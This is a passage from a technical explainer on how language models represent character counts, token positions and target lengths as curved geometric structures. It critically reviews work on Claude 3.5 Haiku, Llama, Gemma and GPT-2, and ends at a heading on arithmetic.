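The circle of months does not come only from how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia, removed the entries for pairs of months, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original co-occurrences. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, which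 would be a more drastic change because it would also affect how often months appear with other words.

The explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. In the researchers' model, a hidden time of year $t$ changes the probability of each seasonal word $i$,

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

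where $t_i$ is the word's own season and $g$ is a symmetric function that peaks at zero. Translation symmetry then follows from the model. The eigenvalues that come from the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the months changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, this hardly affects the top eigenvectors.

In a further test, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. A control using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" failed to recover it, which shows that the circle depends on which words remain.

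### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to other symmetries. A *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a sphere. If co-occurrence stays the same when a group's transformations act on the words, the group determines which functions make up the embedding. For shifts around a cycle, these functions are the waves described earlier.

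One example comes from music, where the 24 major and minor triads are symmetric under transposition and inversion. In 371 Bach chorales, replacing each set of co-occurrences that should be equal under this symmetry with its average preserved 82 percent of the variation between entries. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close. The predicted positions of the chords in the leading plane matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. This plane contains the circle of fifths, the standard map of related keys in music theory.

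Stars are a harder case for the theory, which predicts that a representation of positions in the sky consists of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in the activations of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, and in the expected order in five of the seven models they examined. The evidence from text is weaker. Of 24 astronomy books, they used the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky, so they selected their corpus partly for the property they wanted to explain. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, the correlation was only 0.01.

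Storan and colleagues say that most word families may have no such symmetry. They also note that their theorems are about word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption.

### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues make a weaker assumption than translation symmetry, and it applies to any representation. They suppose that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between the values and falls as it grows:

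$$\operatorname{CosSim}\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

From this they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values, with a factor of $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. In the five-dimensional example above, the similarity at small angles is about $1 - \Delta^2$, so $g'(0) = -1$ and the factor is $\sqrt2$, the same factor by which that curve was longer than a circle. The assumption has to be local because of the ringing, which in the example makes counts 75 characters apart more similar than counts 45 characters apart. Recovering a large distance therefore requires adding up many small steps along the curve.

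The researchers measured such paths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. In OpenAI's text embeddings of dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. They chose this scale after an evenly spaced one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

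The result for years also conflicts somewhat with translation symmetry, under which 1910 and 1920 would be as similar as 1980 and 1990. Haiku's character count has a similar problem, because ten characters make more difference near the start of a line than near the end. Rescaling the count might restore the symmetry, as the logarithm did for years. But the counts would then be unevenly spaced, and the exact formulas of Karkada and colleagues require even spacing.

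### Does the theory reach a count that no word names?

Each row of Karkada and colleagues' matrix represents a word, such as "December", that appears in text. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the character count is 42, but the text contains no word for that number. They cite Haiku's counting curve among the examples their principle should unify, but their experiments cover words for times and places.

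The hidden-variable model may offer a way to extend the theory, since it doesn't require the text to state the variable, but its proof of robustness relies on large eigenvalues that come from the variable affecting many words. The character count affects few words compared with the season. It changes the probability of a newline and, near the margin, of words too long to fit, but in the middle of a line it has almost no influence on the next word. This agrees with the ablation in Haiku, where removing the count subspace did serious damage only before newlines. The large eigenvalues therefore seem to be missing for character count.

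Haiku also doesn't learn one fixed vector for each count, as word2vec does for each word. Its attention heads recompute the count on every line. Co-occurrence could more directly influence how Haiku represents token lengths, which are fixed. If tokens of similar length tend to occur together, the theory might explain the circle of lengths in the embeddings, but that would need a separate test.

The exponential function doesn't fit the count very well either. For an open range, the formulas imply that the first six components account for at most about 91 percent of the variance for any $\sigma$, compared with 95 percent in Haiku. The gap isn't decisive, because averaging over tokens smooths Haiku's curve and raises the share of the slow components.

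For the character count, usefulness seems the better explanation. It explains why the curve sharpens from layer to layer and why it can slide. But it can't explain rippled curves in general, because word2vec also produces them and has no attention heads to use them. The two explanations share most of their mathematics. In both, if similarity depends only on distance and the representation keeps only the leading dimensions, the result is a curve made of slow waves. They differ in whether the similarity comes from the need to tell values apart or from word frequencies.

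### Would PCA show ripples anyway?

One could object that we learn little about language models from the waves, because PCA finds waves in almost any smoothly varying data. Statisticians have long known a version of this problem as the *horseshoe effect*. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They computed how often each pair of members disagreed, then used a method closely related to PCA to map the members in three dimensions, where each party formed a horseshoe.

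To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues placed the members evenly along a line from left to right and measured dissimilarity as $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between two members. This measure is accurate for close neighbours but levels off for distant ones. The model produces horseshoes even though its only political dimension is a straight line. The same exponential appears in Karkada and colleagues' formulas for calendar years.

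Neuroscientists have met the problem in recordings over time. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Maxwell Shinn on "phantom oscillations". Shinn showed that PCA returns oscillating components for signals that are smooth or are shifted copies of each other, even if nothing in them oscillates. Dyer and Kording warn that many different datasets can therefore yield similar components. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a related result in physics, where translation symmetry alone links the principal components to Fourier waves.

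*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes phantom oscillations as recognisable because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The paper argues that its own networks, trained on nuclear physics data, have structure beyond this, including a split between even and odd proton numbers. Haiku's count has no such extra structure. Its helix in the first three components and more complicated twist in the next three are roughly what phantom oscillations would look like.

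The bend is real even if the objection is right. PCA only rotates the data and drops some directions, so it can't turn a straight line into a curve. The House voting records also lie on a curve, because a member slightly further to the right votes differently on a few bills, one still further to the right differs on other bills, and each bill is a separate dimension. It would be a mistake to read that bend as a second political dimension, just as it would be a mistake to conclude from wave-shaped components alone that Haiku computes with waves.

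The ringing is some evidence that the model itself uses few dimensions, because it appears in the cosine similarities without any PCA. In the ideal 150-dimensional code, distant counts are perpendicular, and ringing appears only after the code is reduced to five dimensions.

The ablation and replacement experiments show that these dimensions affect the model's behaviour, so they are not an artifact with no role in the computation. But a smooth curve of some other shape in the same subspace could have produced the same results, so the experiments don't show that the waves matter.

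The alignment in the boundary heads is better evidence on this point. A head's weights come from training the model to predict text, not from an analysis of variance, yet they keep the same offset all along the curve. One head shows only that a linear map can align the count curve with the width curve, but several heads in a layer do this with different offsets. Suppose one head matches a count of 42 with a width of 47, another matches it with 53, and both keep their offsets at other counts. Reversing the first match and then applying the second gives a linear map that takes a width of 47 to 53, 60 to 66 and so on. If both matches are close, and the heads preserve all the dimensions of the two curves, this map slides the width curve along itself by six characters, which a generic bent curve would not allow. A more direct test would fit one linear map from the mean activation for each count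 to the mean for the count five characters later, and then check it on counts left out of the fit.

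## Tests in open-weight models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so only Anthropic can inspect its attention heads. Other researchers have to look for the same mechanism in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech looked for the counting curve in seven such models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained one of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, to make its curve more regular.

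### Which models break lines correctly

T-Tech took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and wrapped them at 150 characters. The documents originally had no newlines, and each filled at least ten lines once wrapped. Some tokenizers have tokens that combine a newline with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech counted any token containing a newline as a newline. A model's accuracy is the share of line breaks at which its most likely next token contains a newline.

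GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, found only 12 to 20 percent of the line breaks, depending on the version. In Pythia, a family of models built for research, accuracy rose from 36 percent with 160 million parameters to 64 percent with 410 million. Google's Gemma-2 models reached 71 to 78 percent and its Gemma-3 models 64 to 75 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reached 61 to 68 percent, except the smallest, which reached 39 percent.

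Larger models score higher within some families, but GPT-2-XL scored 44 points lower than Pythia-410m despite being larger. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more than size, especially how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible, because a model can learn the task only from text with a fixed width. But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in more than their data, and T-Tech didn't train any models to separate the possible causes.

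The accuracy figures don't count newlines predicted in the wrong place. A model that started predicting newlines 30 characters before the margin and kept predicting them until the line ended would get every break right on this measure. Even a good model should miss some breaks, since nothing in the first line of a document shows how wide the lines are.

### The curve in seven models

T-Tech researchers fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. They then ran PCA on the average activations for each count, using the layer where the probe worked best.

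| Model | Line breaks found | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Even the best of these probes is much less accurate than the one for Haiku. If the counts were evenly spread, the typical error would be about 16 characters in Gemma-2-9B and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5 in Haiku.

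Models with better probe scores don't reliably break lines better. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but finds far fewer breaks, so it may fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe's typical error would be about 31 characters, which seems too large for a family that finds most of the breaks. Either the model has a better count in a form that a linear probe misses, or it predicts many newlines too early.

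In every model except GPT-2, three components account for 94 to 98 percent of the variance between the averages, whereas six are needed in Haiku to reach 95 percent. A coarser count may require fewer of the fast waves that sharpen the curve, or averaging may hide those waves. If estimates at single tokens scatter around the true count by 20 characters, roughly the probe's error in Llama, the averaging formula given earlier implies that a wave with a period of 150 characters keeps 70 percent of its amplitude and one with a period of 75 keeps 25 percent. Llama's individual activations could therefore follow a more complicated curve than the averages do.

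### One width and about one turn

Since every line had the same width, T-Tech's results can't separate the character count from the characters remaining. A token with a count of 42 always had 108 characters left, so a model that represented only the remaining space, or only the fraction of the line already filled, would have produced the same averages. The Haiku study doesn't have this problem because it used many widths.

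T-Tech also measured how the curve turns. In the plane of the first two components, each count $c$ has an angle $\theta$, and the researchers fitted a straight line to these angles:

$$\theta(c) = \omega c + b, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi}{|\omega|}$$

The fitted period $T$ was 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech gives these periods in tokens, but the positions are character counts. T-Tech notes that the periods match the line length. Since the counts stop at 150, a period of 155 means only that the curve makes about one turn over the range tested. PCA produces slow waves like this from almost any smooth curve, so the fit isn't evidence that the models count in cycles of 155 characters.

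Todd and colleagues followed the character count in Llama up to 300 and found no second turn of the curve beyond 150 characters. This fits the view that the period comes from the range of counts, but they looked only at three directions found using counts up to 150, and the curve may bend in other directions.

The curve turns more regularly in some models than in others. From one count to the next, it turns in the same direction 99 percent of the time in Llama, 80 percent in Gemma-2-9B and only 58 percent in GPT-2. Whether it runs clockwise or anticlockwise means nothing, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one of the two components reverses the rotation. T-Tech nevertheless reports the direction as a difference between models, with the curve running anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen3 and clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2.

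### Dictionary features and their labels

T-Tech used sparse autoencoders that other groups had published for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. For each model's best layer, it ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their tuning curves varied. Many of the top features have hill-shaped curves, such as one in Llama that peaks at a count of about 62 and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks at about 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole range, although GPT-2's tuning curves are less clean and more concentrated at the ends.

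T-Tech checked whether such features contain the curve by projecting the average activation for each count onto the space spanned by the selected features' directions. For Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five principal components. The gaps were larger for GPT-2.

This result is weaker than the corresponding one for Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the activations of ten features, so each feature had to be active at the right counts and with the right strength, whereas a projection uses the best combination of the feature directions regardless of how active the features are. The projection still shows that the directions together contain the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* recommends searching for groups of features with this property instead of interpreting features one at a time.

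T-Tech also compared the tuning curves with automatically generated descriptions of the features. The descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. T-Tech doesn't say how many were wrong. The descriptions likely missed this role because the distance to the last newline is harder to see in an example text than its topic and wording. Someone who searched the descriptions for features that count characters would probably miss many of them.

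### Removing the helix from Llama

Todd and colleagues also used FineWeb texts, but wrapped them at widths up to 300 characters to test line breaking. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe for the character count reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components accounted for 96.8 percent of the variance between the averages. T-Tech reported 0.79 and 97.1 percent for the same layer. The averages form a helix in these three components.

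For each line, the researchers recorded where the model first predicted a newline and how far this was from the margin, allowing for the length of the next word. The average error was 13.5 characters, and 32.9 when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines. This measure counts only breaks that come too early, which T-Tech's accuracy leaves out. Llama's first newline came too early 34 percent of the time. Most of these errors were small, but some exceeded 40 or even 100 characters and raised the average.

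When Todd and colleagues set the three principal components to zero at layer 5, the error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect. This is consistent with the ablation in Haiku. They measured only line breaking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's other predictions also got worse.

They also removed a different set of three directions, taken from linear probes trained to predict $\cos(2\pi c/155)$, $\sin(2\pi c/155)$ and the count $c$ itself. Together, these values give a position on a helix. The probes predicted the count well, but removing their directions had little effect for widths up to 150 and did damage only in wider text.

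For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is the count and $n$ is noise from unrelated content that averages to zero. The average activations vary only along the first coordinate, so PCA on these averages finds that direction, and removing it removes the count completely. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. Removing the probe's direction instead leaves a value proportional to the sum of the coordinates, $c + 2n$, which still contains the count but with more noise. A probe's direction depends on the directions of both the noise and the count, so it may be a poor guide to what later layers use.

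### Training towards an ideal helix

Todd and colleagues then asked whether Llama would break lines better if its helix were more regular. They left the original weights fixed and trained a *low-rank adapter*, a small addition to the weights of layers 0 to 5. The target for a count of $v$ was the point

$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right)$$

on a perfect helix, measured in the coordinates of the three probes. They chose the period of 155 by fitting the angle of the averages, as T-Tech had done. Before training, they rotated and scaled the helix to match the model's own averages, which gives a target position $\mu_v$ for each count. The training loss was

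$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau\right)^2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu_v$ is the model's current average for a count of $v$, $N$ is the number of counts, and $r_0$ measures how spread out the averages were originally. With $\tau = 0.5$, the second term pushes the scatter $\sigma$ of single tokens around their averages towards half its original value $\sigma_0$.

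The loss doesn't compare the model's predicted tokens with the correct ones, so the training never directly rewards a newline in the right place. However, the training needs the correct count for every token, which is a large part of what the task requires. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same adapter to predict the next token on the same texts reduced it to 4.6. After five or more earlier lines, the two methods differed by only about 0.4 characters.

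Much of the improvement came from avoiding very early line breaks. The original model and both trained versions had similar error distributions close to the margin, so it is unclear whether a more regular helix would help in a case like the aluminum prompt, where whether the word fits depends on two characters.

Ordinary fine-tuning improved line breaking more than training on the helix did, but it hardly changed the helix. Before training, the ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variation between tokens in the probe coordinates. This share rose to 73 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 93 percent with training on the helix. So a model can get much better at line breaking without a much cleaner helix, at least in the probe directions.

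The researchers also copied the three helix coordinates from each trained model into the original, but in both cases the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. This is less surprising given the earlier ablation, where removing these directions did little harm at widths up to 150. The training must have changed other directions too, and those changes account for most of the benefit. To find them, Todd and colleagues looked for the directions in which the original model and the one trained on the helix differed most. At layer 5, copying the top 64 didn't help, and reducing the error to 9.3 characters required 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. Between layers 14 and 20, 64 directions were enough to reduce the error by about as much.

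Training on the helix lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5 to 49.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning left both scores almost unchanged.

### Does the shape of the target matter?

If the improvement depends on the curve, other ways of teaching the model the count should work less well. Todd and colleagues tried several, using the same adapter and texts:

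| Training target | Where the target applies | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | three helix probes | 7.3 |
| Correct count for each token | count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | two wave probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | count probe | 8.4 |
| Model's own averages, scaled up | three helix probes | 9.0 |
| Model's own averages, scaled up | three principal components | 9.6 |
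| Ideal helix | three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | three principal components | 13.2 |
| Correct next token | output | 4.6 |

The curve adds little. Training one linear probe to return the correct count gives an improvement of 5.6 characters, compared with 6.2 for the helix. An evenly spaced line does almost as well. The differences are larger than the variation between the three training runs for each method, but some of the helix's lead may come from tuning, because the line and the circle used settings chosen for the helix. Such settings can matter more than the shape. Scaling up the model's own averages further in the three principal components reduced the error from 9.6 to 7.8.

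Training the model to write a helix in random directions, which had no special connection with the count, gave nearly half of the full improvement. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the count labels. To produce any helix indexed by the count, the early layers have to compute the count more accurately, and the rest of the model may then be able to use the better estimate.

The 13.2 for the principal components is harder to explain. A perfect helix in these components barely helped, even though removing them does serious damage and the model's own averages in the same space did help. Later layers may depend on the irregular shape that Llama already has, so moving the points onto a perfect helix could disrupt those layers. Todd and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the result is evidence against treating Llama's irregular shape as an imperfect version of a perfect helix.

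These results don't show that Llama could work without the curve. The training on a straight line constrained only one direction and left the activations free to curve in all the others. A test of whether curvature is necessary would have to flatten the curve everywhere while keeping the count readable, and then check whether the model still compares the count correctly with different line widths. According to the argument about boundary heads, a single head shouldn't be able to make this comparison if the count lies on a straight line.

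The shape mattered more in Todd and colleagues' other task, answering questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama originally answered 36 percent correctly. Training towards evenly spaced lines raised this to 61 percent, and training towards ideal circles raised it to 73 percent. As with the helix, copying only the improved circles into the original model had almost no effect.

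### Which findings have been repeated

The two studies cover the early part of the mechanism in Haiku much better than the later part:

| Finding in Haiku | Evidence in open-weight models |
|---|---|
| The model predicts newlines in wrapped text | Most families tested, but weak in GPT-2 |
| A linear probe can read the count | Yes, less accurately and usually in later layers |
| The averages lie on a curve in a few dimensions | Yes, in about three dimensions |
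| Dictionary features cover limited ranges of counts | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, less cleanly in GPT-2 |
| Removing the count subspace harms line breaking | Llama-3.1-8B, with no test of other predictions |
| Replacing one count with another changes the decision | Not tested |
| Several early heads build the count from token lengths | Not tested |
| Boundary heads align the count with the line width | Not tested in wrapped text |
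| Characters remaining and next-word length lie in separate subspaces | Not tested |

Todd and colleagues replaced the count representation with a cleaner version of the same count, but they didn't substitute the representation of a different count, which leaves an important gap. Their ablation shows that the subspace matters for line breaking, but not that the model would treat a token as the 20th character of its line if the token received the average activation for a count of 20.

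Dunefsky and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct provides the closest evidence for the twist by the boundary heads. In strings of fixed length, they found three attention heads whose queries follow a curve for the current position and whose keys follow a curve for the target length. In two of the heads, the match is closest when position and length are about equal. The third is skewed towards longer lengths, which resembles the different offsets in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the curves only after the heads had applied their query and key matrices, whereas Gurnee and colleagues also compared them in the residual stream. The Llama result therefore shows that the curves are aligned but not how much of the alignment the heads produce. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication.

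Bassi and Tomar report "twist scores" for three smaller models, but these scores can't detect a pure rotation or an offset between two quantities. A score is high if a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between the average activations for different values of a single quantity, such as the indentation of a line of code. A pure rotation would score zero because it leaves all distances the same.

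## Token position, table rows and countdowns

Researchers found a curve for token position about two years before Gurnee and colleagues described the one for character count. GPT-2 has a learned table of 1,024 vectors, one for each position in its input, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on this table. In the smallest GPT-2 the vectors have 768 dimensions, but three principal components account for 90 percent of the variance, and in those three the positions form a helix. Yedidia remarks that an engineer might have written the position into a single entry as 0, 1, 2 and so on, which would have put the vectors on a straight line.

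Yedidia plotted nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. All but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2-XL, had a clear helix. The Stanford helices were shakier and had more loops. In the OpenAI models, the first 100 or so positions seemed to use a partly different subspace, and the helix became much cleaner without them. Lukas Finnevden had already noticed that the cosine similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically. Gurnee and colleagues count these GPT-2 findings among the earliest observations of ringing.

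In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. Going back five positions always involves the same rotation and the same shift, so an attention head could learn one map for all positions. Another reader thought that the rescaling before each layer would cause problems for a straight line. Gibson (2025) later found that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 tokens, which fits this explanation.

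The helix can't be an artifact of averaging, because GPT-2 has exactly one vector for each position. But PCA produces waves from almost any smooth sequence, and the plots don't show that any attention head uses the rotation. GPT-2 could plausibly use the curve to compare positions a fixed distance apart, though the plots don't test this.

### Neurons tuned to position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found individual neurons that respond to a token's position in Meta's OPT models, which also learn a vector for each position. They recorded whether each MLP neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. To find the neurons that depend on position, they computed the mutual information between position and activity:

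$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is 2,048. The result is zero for a neuron that is equally active at every position, and the researchers kept neurons with a result above 0.05.

Some of these neurons are active in certain ranges of positions and inactive elsewhere, whatever the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, ten neurons together cover every position, and none is redundant. They resemble the ten features that cover the character count in Haiku, except that they are neurons of the model itself. The larger OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters, encode position less explicitly. As with the helix, the activity patterns don't show how later layers use the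 position information.

### A rotation that the designers built in

Many newer models don't learn a table of positions. As a reply under Yedidia's post points out, Mistral and Pythia use rotary position encoding instead. In this method, each attention head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R_\alpha$ for a rotation by $\alpha$, and suppose that one pair turns by $\omega$ per token. A query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ then contribute

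$$(q\,R_{m\omega})(k\,R_{n\omega})^{\mathsf T} = q\,R_{(m-n)\omega}\,k^{\mathsf T}$$

to the attention score. The two positions have dropped out, and only the distance between the tokens remains. Jane Street, a trading firm, describes the general case on its blog: if a position encoding acts linearly on queries and keys, one square matrix between the two determines its whole effect on the score. In rotary encoding, that matrix is a rotation by the token distance.

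Designers can build token position into a model because the software tracks each token's position. A fixed angle per token can't encode the character count, because tokens differ in length, so the model has to learn that count.

Like rotary encoding, a boundary head makes its score depend on a difference. Rotary encoding rotates a vector by an amount that depends on its position, whereas a boundary head applies the same learned twist at every token, and the character count determines where the vector lies on the curve. Rotary encoding also rotates only the queries and keys, so it doesn't write a position into the residual stream for later layers to use.

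### Rows and columns of tables

A markdown table is plain text with vertical bars between the cells, so a model reading one isn't given row or column numbers. Gurnee and colleagues used 20 synthetic tables to look for representations of these numbers in Haiku. One family of dictionary features is active on the first bar of a row, with different features for different rows. Another family does the same for columns. Knowing the column should help the model predict whether the next cell contains text or a number.

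The researchers also trained probes for the row and column indices on larger synthetic tables. The similarities between the probes show ringing. In three principal components, the probes follow a curve shaped like the seam of a baseball, similar to the curve of the simulated points on a sphere.

The only evidence for these table indices is a shape in a plot. Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment that removed or replaced an index. The indices are also easy to confuse with other quantities. If the cells have similar widths, the column index rises with the row's character count, which has its own ringing curve, and the row index rises with the number of tokens since the table began. Tables with very uneven cells could separate these quantities. The model might use the column index to find the cell directly above, but this requires a head that matches equal indices in different rows, and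 the study doesn't identify one.

### Counting words down to a target

Dunefsky and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a model uses this geometry outside line breaking. They first asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to ten words, nearly all the sentences were exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

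To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in that number. Suppose the target is six words in one prompt and ten in the other, and both answers start with the same five words. The researchers would cut the ten-word answer off after the fifth word and replace the activation on the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, with the one from the six-word prompt. If the model then gives a high score to "telescope", the sixth word of the shorter answer, it is behaving as though the target were six words.

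The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, so later tokens must have read the length from "-word" by layer 18. The researchers then measured how much each attention head in layer 18 copies from "-word" to the answer tokens. Only three heads copy a noticeable amount. Head 28 contributes most fairly early in the sentence, head 24 from the middle, and head 30 at the end. Their total output grows smoothly and is largest just before the target, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

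The countdown heads seem to work by comparison rather than by storing a number that goes down by one with each word. At every token, the query carries the current position and the key carries the target length, so the model can make a new estimate of what remains without storing the last one. Dunefsky and colleagues don't trace how the current position gets into the query.

It is also unclear whether the heads respond to the number of words left or to the share of the sentence already written. The researchers plotted the heads' output against that share to combine sentences of different lengths. On that scale, a head that always responds three words before the end would peak halfway through a six-word sentence and 85 percent of the way through a 20-word one. Haiku's boundary heads respond at a fixed number of characters from the margin, but the plot for Llama can't establish whether its heads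 respond at a fixed number of words from the end of the sentence.

### Target lengths that the prompt doesn't state

The closest parallel to line breaking is the task with repeated strings, in which Llama has to infer the length and stores it on the closing delimiters. To test whether the model represents inferred and stated lengths in the same way, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys of the three countdown heads across three types of prompt: requests for a sentence of a given length, random strings of characters between backticks, and DNA sequences. The three heads share one set of keys because Llama saves memory by using one set for every eight heads.

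For each length in one type of prompt, the similarity to the keys of another type had a single peak. The best-matching lengths were close to proportional,

$$\ell_B \approx m\,\ell_A ,$$

where $m$ works like an exchange rate between units such as words and characters. Straight-line fits to the matches had an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. A stated number of words and an inferred number of characters can therefore produce nearly the same key.

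One possible reason is that the heads measure everything in tokens. Most short English words are one token, and the number of tokens in a random string is roughly proportional to its length. The researchers don't test this explanation. If it is right, Llama's heads wouldn't need the correction for token length that Haiku's counting heads make, and the two models would compare lengths in the same way but measure them differently.

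The similarities between keys and queries also show ringing, as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues take this and the matching curves as a sign that different models share the mechanism. So far the comparison covers two models and is based on plots and similarities. The causal evidence in Llama is about where the model stores the target length.

### Looking for other countdowns

To find out where else Llama uses these heads, the researchers built a probe from the sentence task. They took the average attention output of layer 18 at, say, two words before the end of a sentence, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They then ran such probes over 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and 5,000 chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the passages with high scores, and the researchers picked out the ones they found interesting:

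| Text | What the model has to count | How it can know the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | Characters, usually up to 280 | By recognising that the text is a tweet |
| DNA sequences | Letters | From earlier sequences of the same length |
| Lists of coin tosses | The letters H and T | From a number stated earlier in the answer |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of files) | 64 hexadecimal characters | From the prefix "sha256" |
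| Haiku poems | Syllables and lines | From the 5-7-5 form |
| Rounded numbers | Decimal digits | From the requested precision |
| Tables drawn in plain text | The width of a cell | From the row above |

The news articles don't mark where a tweet begins, so the model has to detect the tweet before it can apply the length limit. In the haiku example, the probe's score was highest on the newline after the second line and negative on the newline after the first.

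These examples need follow-up before they can count as findings. The researchers chose them by hand and don't say how many high-scoring passages had nothing to do with a countdown. The probe compares words near the end of a sentence with all other words, so it may partly detect a general sign that something is about to finish. It also reads the output of the whole attention layer, so a high score needn't come from the three countdown heads.

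The DNA sequences gave Dunefsky and colleagues the idea for the repeated-string task and its patching experiment, and that lead held up. There is no such experiment for the tweets, poems and hashes. The researchers also don't report removing the three heads in any task. The most direct test of the claim that one mechanism handles all these cases would be to remove the heads and check whether the model then misjudges the endings of sentences, strings and tweets alike.

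### Answers with no target length

Most answers have no set length, but a model's activations still contain some information about how long they will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in answers by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes with a countdown that predicts the total length at the end of the prompt and then subtracts one for every token. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe that read every token had an error at least one token smaller than the countdown's. In those cases, the activations must contain information about length that the model gained while writing the answer.

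The estimate can also rise. In mathematics answers by another model, Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model was about to retract a step, but fell by 0.7 at comparable tokens. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may simply give a high weight to the word "Wait". In Llama-3.1-8B, adding or subtracting the probe's direction made answers longer or shorter, so the direction does affect length. They didn't look for a curve, and a linear probe would succeed with or without one. Their results are therefore not evidence that models compare two curves or subtract 1 at each token.

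### Numbers in arithmetic

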